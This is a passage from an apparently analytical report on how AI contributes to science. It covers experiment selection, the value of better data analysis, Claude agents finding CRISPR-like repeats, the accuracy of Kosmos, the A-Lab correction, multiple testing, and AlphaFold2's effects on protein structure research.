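Edwards and colleagues note that their system is still unproven in a live campaign. A good outcome there would not be enough to show that the language model helped, because a campaign that runs many reactions is likely to find a good one however they are chosen. As in mass screening, the best of 10,000 random reactions will usually beat the best of 100. An automated laboratory could therefore beat an earlier record set with fewer reactions even if its language model contributed nothing.

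For a fair comparison, different methods would each choose the same number of reactions to run in the same laboratory. A language model that sees the results could choose one group, the same model without the results could choose a second, and an ordinary optimiser could choose a third. Running all three groups on the same plates would give them the same reagents and equipment. If the first two groups did equally well, the model's knowledge might still be valuable, but the laboratory could have run the model's reactions in one batch. The laboratory would also need to remeasure each group's best recipes, since the highest of thousands of noisy readings is usually too high.

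One campaign with results and one without may still be too few to compare. For the Cell Painting feature on which true results raised the average only from 12.8 hits to 14.3, individual campaigns varied by one or two hits. A laboratory that ran one of each would have had a 10% to 20% chance of getting more hits from the campaign without results. For the feature with the largest gain, one of each would have been plenty.

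The laboratory should also decide in advance whether success means finding the best candidates or predicting the rest accurately, because the two goals can conflict. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to guide searches through 36 sets of protein measurements. Predictions for variants held back from the search had a correlation with their measured ranking of about 0.53 when the model chose which variants to measure, and about 0.57 when the choice was random. Rohr and colleagues found the same conflict with catalysts, where searching for the best candidates left poorer data for predicting the rest.

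## Getting more out of results already in hand

A better analysis needs only results that the laboratory already has, while experiments chosen by optimisers or language models still have to be run. In some cases statisticians can state the benefit of a better analysis exactly, as the number of extra experiments that would have provided as much information.

### How much data a better analysis is worth

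Suppose a chemist measures a compound's potency 100 times and could estimate it with either the mean or the median (the middle reading). If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the mean of n readings has a standard error of σ/√n, and the median has one of about 1.25σ/√n. Because these errors shrink with the square root of the number of readings, the median needs about 1.57 times as many readings to match the mean. Its efficiency is therefore 64% (1/1.57), meaning it uses 64% of the information the mean uses. With 100 readings, switching from the median to the mean improves the estimate as much as keeping the median and running 57 more tests.

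The median is sometimes a better choice than the mean. If one reading in 20 has ten times the usual scatter, perhaps because a robot sometimes misses the well, the mean needs about 3.5 times as many readings to be as precise as the median. A skilled analyst therefore checks how the errors are distributed before choosing a method.

Better analysis can extract only so much from a dataset. When the errors in repeated measurements follow a bell curve, no unbiased estimate is more precise than the mean, a limit statisticians call the Cramér–Rao bound. An AI analyst could not improve on a chemist who already uses the mean. There is more room for improvement when the data are complicated and the usual analysis misses much of the information in them.

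At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, two particle physics experiments, ATLAS and CMS, search for collisions that produce a pair of Higgs bosons. These are very rare, and many ordinary collisions resemble them. Physicists therefore report an upper limit on how often pairs appear, as a multiple of the rate that theory predicts. They also calculate the limit they would typically get if there were no pairs at all. The lower this expected limit, the more sensitive the search.

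With the collisions recorded up to 2016, the expected limit was 10 for ATLAS and 12.8 for CMS. By 2022 both experiments had analysed about 3.8 times as much data, and the limits had fallen to 2.9 and 2.5. When look-alike collisions are the main problem, the limit falls roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so the extra collisions explain only a factor of about two. ATLAS would have needed about three times as much data as it had in 2022 to get the rest of the improvement from data alone, and CMS almost seven times as much.

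ATLAS provided a cleaner comparison in 2024, when it reanalysed essentially the same collisions and its expected limit fell from 2.9 to 2.4. Since (2.9/2.4)² is 1.46, the new analysis improved the limit as much as about 46% more data would have. The collider took four years to produce the original collisions, so collecting that much more data would have taken almost two more years.

Machine learning contributed to these gains by helping to recognise the sprays of particles that come from bottom quarks, the most common product of a Higgs boson's decay. The limits don't show how much it contributed, because the 2024 analysis also included more of the ways in which a pair can decay. To see how much a better filter can help, suppose an old one keeps 50% of the true pairs and 5% of the look-alikes, and a new one keeps 60% and 4%. The amount of data a search needs is inversely proportional to (share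 of pairs kept)² / (share of look-alikes kept). This ratio rises from 5 to 9, so the new filter helps as much as collecting 80% more data.

### What the records leave out

Information theory sets a ceiling on all such gains, called the data-processing inequality:

I(θ; Z) ≤ I(θ; Y)

Here Y is the recorded results, Z is anything an analyst computes from them, and I(θ; Y) is the expected information gain about θ, the quantity the laboratory wants to know. Processing the results can preserve or reduce that information but cannot add to it.

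In the dose problem, the first halving test gave 0.53 bits if it was wrong one time in ten. If someone copies such results into a database and gets one entry in ten wrong, each entry provides only 0.32 bits, and no program given only the database can recover the rest.

An analyst can also use outside information, as crystallographers do when they interpret X-ray data with the help of a predicted structure. What the analyst can learn is then limited by the results and the outside information together. A pattern can go unnoticed in a database for years, so earlier analysts may have fallen short of what was possible.

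Records of cause and effect often fall short of what researchers want to know. Suppose a hospital's records show that 80 of 100 patients who took a drug recovered, against 50 of 100 who did not. The drug may have raised the chance of recovery from 50% to 80%. But the same totals could arise if the drug did nothing and doctors gave it mostly to patients with mild cases:

| | Mild cases that recovered | Severe cases that recovered | All recoveries |
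|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 of 100 |
| Did not take it | 18 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 50 of 100 |

In the table, 90% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases recover with or without the drug. If the hospital recorded how ill each patient was, an analyst could discover this by comparing patients who were equally ill. If it recorded only the drug and the outcome, the data would fit both explanations equally well, even with records from a million patients. An experiment that assigned the drug by coin toss would distinguish between them, because severity would no longer influence who took it.

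*Who's Working On It?*, an essay on AI-controlled experiments, questions whether programs that only analyse data deserve the name "AI scientist". They depend on data that people collected and don't run experiments, which can reveal causes as well as correlations.

Genetic data can sometimes help extract evidence about causes from existing records, through a method called Mendelian randomisation. Which of a parent's gene variants a child inherits is largely a matter of chance, so comparing people with and without a variant that raises the level of some protein is a little like running a randomised trial. If people with the variant have less of a disease, the protein may protect against it. The method works only if the variant affects the disease solely through that protein, which the records may not establish.

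### A search through a DNA database

DNA databases are a good place to look for unnoticed patterns because they have grown much faster than anyone can read them. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes how scientists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeated sequence in bacterial DNA. Anthropic, which develops Claude, formed a research group in spring 2026 to see whether AI could make such discoveries more systematically.

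The group's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains why ordinary software misses some of them. Such software typically sorts sequences by features that somebody chose in advance, so it overlooks oddities outside those features. A human expert could notice them but can't read billions of sequences.

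The group asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026), the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 agent sessions. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while another reviewed it. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and sent 19 reports to human reviewers.

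One report described a system in viruses that infect bacteria. An AI agent was reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme when it noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The researchers named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and 3 to 21 copies of a repeated unit about 200 DNA letters long. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, so only the repeats and the partner gene were potentially new.

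Finding the pattern took no new experiment, so it counts as data interpretation. The virus probably uses the repeats for something, because in published measurements from one infected bacterium, RNA copied from them made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the group had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on this RNA. As of mid-October 2026, Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reported that nobody knew what ART does and that there was no evidence it could edit genes.

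Some biologists think the remaining work is harder. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by the biologist Lucas Harrington. He argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often easy, and that the real discoveries come from working out what the system does. On that view, the 21 hours of analysis produced a good question for a laboratory to answer.

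The other dispute is about who found the pattern first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. The team had studied the enzymes for four years and said it had known about the repeats for more than one. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists have no access to them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Mestre does not allege deliberate copying. Recul reports that he thinks it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

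According to the technical report, people did not intervene in the search, but afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code", in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems are very good at grunt work when experts in the field direct them.

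If Anthropic is right that nothing leaked and Mestre is right that the findings match, the agents independently found in a day something that specialists already knew. That would weaken the claim of a first discovery, but it would still be evidence that AI can interpret data quickly. If unpublished notes had reached the model, the result would be much weaker evidence of that ability. Either way, the search had no control group. Ordinary software can find repeated DNA once somebody thinks to look for it, so a useful comparison would give biologists with such software the same database and task. Without that comparison, nobody knows how many hours the agents saved.

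### An AI analyst checked by experts

A single striking find gives little idea of how often an AI analyst is right. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured this for Edison Scientific's system of the same name. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective, and it works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, it runs up to ten tasks, some analysing the data and others searching the literature. It stores summaries of the results in a shared record, which it uses to plan the next cycle. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement cites code from the run or a paper.

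The developers took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. They asked expert scientists to check each statement by doing their own analysis or searching the literature, without seeing the code or paper that Kosmos cited.

| Type of statement | Share the experts supported | Equivalent count |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
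| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Kosmos was least reliable at synthesis, or saying what the results mean. The sample had only 19 such statements, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Errors also compound when a conclusion rests on several statements. If five statements each had a 79.4% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, all five would be right only 32% of the time.

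AI systems seem to do better when the task has a definite answer. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* describes a test in which Claude received unformatted instrument files from a contract laboratory and calculated that a compound was 96.4% pure, compared with the laboratory's own figure of 96.33%. But even simple steps can fail without the right tools. Anthropic reports that when researchers asked several agents to retrieve virus sequences from a public database, even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when a conventional program did the retrieval.

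Mitchener and colleagues describe seven discoveries by Kosmos, three of which reproduced findings that other researchers had already made. One dataset came from mice whose brains had been cooled to protect them from injury. Kosmos found the same main change as the original team, in the chemistry of nucleotides, which are the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also concluded that the brains were recycling old nucleotides instead of making new ones. But the dataset recorded only the amount of each chemical at one moment, which cannot show whether an amount rose because the brain made more of the chemical or used less of it. The developers accept that this conclusion is not definitive.

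Another run used data from solar cells made under different conditions. Kosmos reproduced the original team's finding that humidity during heating was critical. It also found that cells made with more solvent vapour in the air during an earlier step produced less current. The team had not reported this relationship and later validated it independently. Better interpretation thus yielded a new result from finished experiments, although the analysis included only 23 cells.

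Kosmos also used Mendelian randomisation to look for proteins that affect heart scarring. It and the human analysts each identified 32 proteins, 31 of them the same. Both ranked SOD2, a protein that limits damage from reactive oxygen, as the most likely to protect the heart. But the researchers had given Kosmos the same data and told it which software packages to use, so the agreement is better evidence of competent execution than of independent insight. One step of its analysis failed because of data-handling errors, and it switched to another method. It then proposed that a gene variant disrupts the site where a small RNA molecule binds, but databases of predicted binding sites list no such site there. Laboratory tests of the SOD2 hypothesis were still under way.

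The developers also estimated how much time Kosmos saves. Seven academic groups said that a full run's findings would have taken them about six months on average. A second estimate allows 15 minutes for each of the 1,500 papers Kosmos read and two hours for each of its 166 analyses, which comes to 707 hours, or about four months. However, a specialist might need far fewer papers to reach the same finding. Neither estimate subtracts the time people need to find the fifth of statements that are wrong.

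### When automated interpretation went wrong

Nobody found such errors before publication in the case of the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 targets that calculations had predicted to be stable. Robots mixed and heated the powders. An X-ray instrument then recorded how each sample scattered a beam, and software compared the resulting pattern of peaks with the one expected for the target.

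Outside chemists soon disputed the results. Some, including Robert Palgrave of University College London, argued that the software had misidentified many of the samples and that none of the compounds was new. One of their main objections was that the calculations assumed each metal in a compound occupies its own fixed positions in the crystal. Many real compounds are disordered, meaning that two metals share the same positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns, so a known disordered compound may look like a new ordered one.

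In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* in Nature. They had re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They removed one further compound because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

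The main failure was in data interpretation. The conclusions changed when people reread the patterns that the instrument had already recorded from the robots' samples. The claim of novelty was also an error of interpretation, since chemists could check it against existing records without making anything. If the objection about disorder is right, the predictive model that supplied the targets was also at fault, because it left out a common feature of real crystals. None of this is evidence that the A-Lab's method of choosing recipes was poor, although misread data can affect that choice too, because software that records a false success may not try another recipe.

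The correction is more favourable to the A-Lab than its critics were, since it upheld 90% of the remaining successes. But the A-Lab team did the re-analysis itself, with outside reviewers checking it. The team removed the four inconclusive compounds because X-ray diffraction alone could not establish whether they were present. More careful analysis of the same patterns would not overcome this limit of the measurement.

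### How cheap analysis creates work for the laboratory

An AI analyst can also produce false findings without making any mistakes. Scientists often treat a result as a finding if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If an analyst tests 1,000 false hypotheses by this rule, about 50 will look like findings. Few teams could test 1,000 hypotheses on one dataset when each analysis took a person a week, but an AI system can do it overnight.

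Suppose a team tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and its data are good enough to detect 80% of true effects. It gets 40 true findings and about 48 false ones. Now suppose an AI system lets it test another 9,000 less promising hypotheses, of which 50 are true. The team then has 80 true findings mixed with 495 false ones. It has doubled its true findings, but to identify them it must follow up 575 findings instead of 88. If it has money for only 88 follow-up experiments and picks the findings at random, it will confirm about 12 true effects at most, compared with 40 before. Ranking the findings by the strength of their evidence would help, but laboratory capacity would still limit how many the team could confirm.

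Statisticians have several remedies. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of hypotheses, so each of 1,000 tests must meet a threshold of 0.005%. Kosmos applied this correction in its search for heart proteins, using a threshold that corresponds to about 1,400 tests. A second remedy is to look for findings in half of the data and check them in the other half, called held-out data. A third is replication, or repeating the experiment. The table shows each remedy applied to the first 1,000 hypotheses.

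| Method | True effects found, out of 50 | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold, no correction | 40 | 48 |
| Bonferroni correction | 5 | fewer than 0.1 |
| Find in half the data, check in the other half | 13 | 2 |
| 5% threshold, then repeat all 88 experiments | 32 | 2 |

All the remedies remove most false findings, but the two that use only existing data also miss most of the true effects. The team would need about three times as much data to detect 80% of the true effects under the Bonferroni correction. Less strict corrections limit the share of findings that are false rather than trying to avoid any false finding, and they lose fewer true effects. Replication keeps most of the true effects because its 88 new experiments add information.

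Corrections for multiple testing also work only if the analyst counts every test. If an agent analyses data in 20 independent ways and reports only the best result, that result has a 64% chance of passing the 5% threshold even when there is no real effect. Kosmos links each statement to the code behind it, which helps people see what it tried.

Held-out data are no longer a fair test if an agent keeps revising its hypothesis until the data support it. A language model may also have been trained on text about the data. After Kosmos analysed nerve cell measurements already discussed in an online paper, its developers repeated the run with models trained before the paper appeared and got the same main results.

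Errors that affect the whole dataset are harder to remove. In the hospital example, the drug would appear to work in both halves of the records because doctors had favoured mild cases throughout. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because the difference between 80% and 50% is not due to chance. Even replication can repeat the error if the new experiment has the same weakness. If the A-Lab remeasured its four inconclusive samples with the same X-ray method, they would probably remain inconclusive, so chemists would need a different kind of measurement to identify them.

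## Protein structure prediction and the experiments it was expected to replace

Reanalysing old data works only if somebody has already run the experiment. AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, is the best-known attempt to do without one. Google DeepMind released it in 2021, and its developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. The program does one clearly defined job that laboratories had done for decades, so researchers can check whether laboratories stopped doing it.

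### The cost of a structure and the clues from evolution

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that affects what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists can work out the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, and public databases hold hundreds of millions of these sequences. Finding the shape costs far more. The economists Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that one structure can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, researchers have deposited about 130,000 different protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, covering fewer than 0.1% of known proteins.

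A computer can't find the shape by trying every possibility. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Trying 10¹³ of them per second would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

AlphaFold2 narrows the search with evidence from evolution. It first collects the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. Suppose the 12th and 80th amino acids touch in the folded protein and attract each other because they have opposite charges. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may stop working unless a second mutation reverses the other. The two positions therefore tend to change together across thousands of related proteins. The program can use this pattern to predict that they are close, even though 67 amino acids separate them along the chain.

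A neural network turns many such clues into a position for every atom and gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Like older methods, it can use the known structures of related proteins, but it performs nearly as well without them, so it can make good predictions even when no related protein has a known structure.

### Blind tests of accuracy

Since 1994, developers have tested their prediction programs in a competition called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years the organisers release the sequences of proteins whose measured structures are not yet public. Competitors submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements.

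The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.) The score is the average of the four percentages. If 70% of the amino acids are within 1 Å, 90% within 2 Å, 98% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 89.5.

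CASP's assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. Until 2016, the winning teams' average scores rarely exceeded 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in the 2020 round, CASP14. John Moult, who founded CASP, said that "in some sense" the problem was solved.

For single proteins, that judgement has held up. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) report almost no improvement in the 2024 round, CASP16, in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. They think that most predictions already match the measured structures to within the uncertainty of the measurements. Large proteins remain harder. Only three of the 21 targets on which even the best prediction scored below 90 came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

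Predictions of several proteins bound together are less reliable. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30% of these targets were highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. Antibodies bound to their targets were especially difficult because the two don't evolve together as the parts of one protein do, so their sequences contain few paired changes for a program to use. Predictions of how small molecules bind to proteins, which matter for drug design, often fell short of experimental accuracy. For RNA, predictions were very poor unless a related structure was already available.

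According to CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment* (2026), the organisers aimed the 2026 round at these weaknesses. The first results came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs in parallel and chooses among their candidates. The rankings show how the teams compared, but not how close their predictions came to the measured structures, so they don't establish that antibodies are no longer hard to predict.

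### Decades of experiments as training data

DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on the Protein Data Bank. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit their structures there to publish papers about them. Determining 130,000 structures experimentally at $100,000 each would have cost $13 billion. DeepMind didn't have to pay for these experiments because other people had run them for other reasons and made the results public in a standard form.

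Many teams have tried similar methods on RNA, which has far fewer known structures than proteins do, and the results have been poor. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the shortage of training data is the most likely reason, although RNA may also be harder to predict. Results on antibodies also suggest that training data matters. AlphaFold3, the program's successor, becomes much less accurate on antibody complexes that don't resemble its training data, according to *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes*.

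General-purpose AI systems depend on stored data too. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to predict structures from sequences. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but their accuracy dropped sharply when they couldn't.

Some of the structures in the Protein Data Bank came from structural genomics, an effort to speed up the experiments used to determine protein structures. From 2000 to 2015, the US National Institutes of Health's Protein Structure Initiative funded large centres that used robots to solve structures in bulk. The centres often chose proteins from families in which no structure had been solved. Critics objected that many of these proteins were of little interest to biologists, and that the money would have done more good in ordinary research grants.

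AlphaFold2 was trained partly on those structures, a use the critics could hardly have considered, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to its accuracy. Their share of the archive would be a poor guide, because the first structure from an unfamiliar family probably improves a model more than another version of a well-known enzyme. Retraining AlphaFold2 without the centres' structures would be a better test. If its accuracy fell a lot, the programme would be a case in which mass experiments proved useful later by making a predictive model possible.

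### Experiments continued at the same rate

DeepMind published its first 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and expanded the collection to more than 200 million a year later. If laboratories had begun to rely on these predictions instead of experiments, the number of newly measured structures should have fallen.

Hill and Stein looked for such a fall in 61,638 protein structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024. They counted each large batch of near-identical structures once and left out proteins of the Covid-19 virus, which had caused a temporary rush. After July 2021 researchers deposited structures at the same rate as before, or perhaps slightly faster. More than 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects. The journals *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing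 measured structures at similar rates.

AlphaFold2's average confidence for the proteins that laboratories solved fell by only one point on the 100-point scale, a small change when individual proteins typically differ from the average by more than ten points. A larger fall would be expected if laboratories had kept up their output but left the easy proteins to the program and turned to those it predicts with low confidence. Hill and Stein contrast this result with a 2026 study by Qian, who compared proteins within narrow classes and found researchers moving away from the best-predicted ones. Some replacement may therefore be happening on a scale too small to affect the total.

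### Predictions as a way to read crystal data

AlphaFold2 did change how laboratories work. About three-quarters of the structures in Hill and Stein's sample came from X-ray crystallography. Crystallographers usually recover the missing phases by molecular replacement, which starts from a similar structure, either solved or predicted. As a rule of thumb, a solved protein can serve as a template if it shares at least 30% of the new protein's sequence.

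Before the release, crystallographers used molecular replacement for just under half of the proteins with no solved relative. Afterwards, that share rose by 21 percentage points. The share rose by 12 points for proteins whose closest solved relative shared up to 33% of their sequence, and by five to seven points for those with closer relatives, where more than 90% of projects already used the method. By the end of the period, among crystal structures solved by molecular replacement with a reported template, AlphaFold2 had supplied the template for more than half of those without a similar solved protein and about 10% of the others.

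The five-to-seven-point rise among proteins with close relatives may partly reflect a general trend, such as better software. If a trend of that size also applied to proteins without relatives, AlphaFold2 would account for about 14 to 16 of the 21 points. This is still a large change, and its timing and the reported templates suggest that AlphaFold2 caused it.

The gain belongs mainly to data interpretation, with an element of model building where a prediction replaces experimental phasing.

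Predictions also help with cryo-electron microscopy, which reconstructs a protein's shape from many images of frozen molecules. Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool (2024), in *AlphaFold two years on*, describe a team that found an unknown protein in its images while studying a fat-transporting machine in mycobacteria. The team could trace the protein's rough shape but needed the predictions to identify it. It searched the database of predictions for a match, found a protein called LucB, and confirmed the match with a laboratory test.

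### Do people who use AlphaFold2 solve more structures?

If AlphaFold2 makes crystal data easier to read, its users should finish more structures. *AI in Science*, a study for the Innovation Growth Lab (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), found that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted 45% more structures than other structural biologists, and 49% more structures of previously unsolved proteins. For whole laboratories, the increases were 27% and 44%.

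Ampudia Vicente and Richardson identified adopters by their citations of AlphaFold2, or of work that built on it. They matched adopters with non-adopters who had similar locations, fields, publication records and citation counts, and compared how each group's output changed after the first citation. Comparing changes removes differences that stay constant, such as a researcher always having been more productive than average.

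Matching doesn't remove differences that arise at the moment of adoption. Suppose a crystallographer wins a large grant in 2022 to study a new family of proteins. The work produces ten structures, and the papers cite AlphaFold2 because the crystallographer used its predictions. The method would count this person as an adopter whose output rose after adoption, even if the grant would have produced the same ten structures without AlphaFold2. Adopting laboratories also submitted more structures on average even after matching. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson accept that systematic differences may explain some of their findings.

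If the rise in newly solved proteins occurred only because ambitious researchers adopt every new tool, users of other recent methods should show similar increases, but those increases were mostly small or absent. The rise was also much larger among researchers who used AlphaFold2 as a method than among those who cited it only as background. However, a crystallographer with a new structure to publish has more reason to cite AlphaFold2 than most other tools, so the comparison with other methods can't rule out that the timing of citations explains some of the increase.

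The finding and the flat total could both be correct. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) links 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold2. If the researchers behind those structures produced 45% more than they would have without the program, then for every 100 structures deposited, they would otherwise have contributed about 14 instead of 20.5, and the field would have produced about 94. AlphaFold2 would then have raised the field's output by only 7%, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. The increase would be smaller still if adopters took grants or time on X-ray equipment from other laboratories.

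### Which proteins researchers choose to study

Sun and colleagues also examined which proteins laboratories chose. The proportion of new structures that came from proteins unlike those already solved fell by 1.2 percentage points a year until AlphaFold2's release, then stopped falling. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than if the old trend had continued.

The change came mainly from papers citing AlphaFold2 and from proteins that the program predicts with high confidence. If AlphaFold2 caused the change, it improved the choice of experiments, because its predictions made unfamiliar proteins seem more promising to study. But the citations are weaker evidence of this than they appear, because a predicted template is most useful for studying a protein with no relative of known structure. Papers on such proteins would cite AlphaFold2 more often even if it hadn't influenced which proteins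 researchers chose.

Structures from papers citing AlphaFold2 fit their experimental data somewhat less well than other structures did. The difference disappeared when Sun and colleagues compared structures whose data had the same resolution. This suggests that AlphaFold2's users were taking on harder proteins rather than working less carefully.

Many more biologists use structures than measure them. To see whether the predictions affected this wider group, Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from a curated database. About 8% of the database's proteins had a measured structure before AlphaFold2, and these serve as the control group because a prediction added little to what was known about them. For the rest, the prediction was often the first detailed information about their shape.

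The two groups were very different to begin with. Solved proteins already had 9 to 18 times as many papers each, depending on the method of counting, so it would make no sense to expect both groups to gain the same number of papers. Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead:

relative change = (unsolved after / unsolved before) / (solved after / solved before) − 1

Suppose papers on solved proteins rise from 1,000 a year to 1,100, while papers on unsolved ones rise from 500 to 660. The first group has grown by a factor of 1.10 and the second by 1.32, so research on unsolved proteins has increased by 20% relative to research on solved ones (1.32/1.10 = 1.20). This 20% measures the effect of AlphaFold2 only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without it. They had grown at similar rates before its release, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

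By this measure, research on previously unsolved proteins, excluding papers that report structures, rose by 16% to 25% over the whole period after the release and by 35% to 40% by 2024. The increase was smaller, at 7% to 17%, when Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if a fairly distant relative had a structure.

These are relative figures, so part of the increase could come from research shifting away from solved proteins. It is also unclear how much of the increase AlphaFold2 caused. If a rise of 35% were entirely additional research, about a quarter of the 2024 papers on unsolved proteins would not otherwise have existed. But only about 2% of all protein papers that year cited any of the three main AlphaFold papers. Papers on unsolved proteins cited them about 50% more often than papers on solved ones, which supports a link. Still, most of the additional papers must have come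 from people who didn't cite the program. Hill and Stein suggest that many researchers use it without citing it. Others may have followed up work by people who used it.

Sun and colleagues found a similar shift in a different set of papers. They used a language model to identify papers that probably relied on structural information, and compared them with other papers about genes. By 2025 the first group's focus on genes without a measured structure had risen by about five percentage points relative to the second group's. A general change in biologists' interests would probably have affected both groups.

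Hill and Stein give an example from research on fertilisation in zebrafish. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that an egg protein called Bouncer was essential but not how it recognised sperm. Nobody had solved the structure of another protein, Tmem81, or connected it with reproduction, but AlphaFold2 predicted its structure. The prediction led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join into a complex that recognises Bouncer, and further experiments supported this.

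AI contributed to that result in two ways. The team used a predicted structure where it would otherwise have needed a measured one (model building), and the prediction suggested what to test next (selection). But Pauli's laboratory probably wouldn't have spent $100,000 measuring the structure of a protein with no known role in fertilisation. Most of the other structures in the collection probably wouldn't have been measured either. Measuring even the first 365,000 at that price would have cost $36.5 billion. AlphaFold2 has therefore mostly stood in for experiments that nobody was going to run, which helps explain how it could be so useful without reducing the number of experiments people ran.

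### No shift in early drug research

Hill and Stein made the same comparison for drug research, using ChEMBL, a public database of tests that measure how small molecules interact with proteins. They found no significant increase in tests on previously unsolved proteins. The estimate is imprecise because only 1% of the proteins had any such test between 2017 and 2024. ChEMBL also omits much of drug companies' work because they often don't publish it. The result is weak evidence that AlphaFold2 had no effect, but it doesn't support claims of a large one.

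One possible reason is that structural biologists had already solved the proteins that matter for drugs. Hill and Stein doubt this, because a US government programme estimates that drugs could target up to 4,500 proteins, but approved drugs target only about 15% of them. They think it more likely that companies need evidence linking a protein to a disease before they look for a drug against it. A structure alone doesn't provide this evidence. Papers on how previously unsolved proteins contribute to disease have increased, so drug research may follow later. Even then, better structures would not fix the weak tests that let so many poor candidates into trials.

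### Where confident predictions are wrong

Even a very accurate prediction may be too crude for some purposes. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared 102 predictions with electron density maps, which show where the electrons in a crystal are. Crystallographers build a structure by fitting atoms into such a map. The researchers made the maps using AlphaFold predictions but not the structures other laboratories had deposited, so any bias in the maps should have favoured AlphaFold.

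The deposited structures had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, compared with only 0.56 for the predictions. Part of the gap was because many predictions were slightly warped or had whole sections at the wrong angle. Correcting this raised their average correlation to 0.67. The table shows how far the predicted amino acids were from their positions in the deposited structures.

| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Share more than 2 Å away |
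|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Experimental structures of the same protein also differ, but by less. The median difference was 0.3 Å when laboratories measured the protein in two different kinds of crystal.

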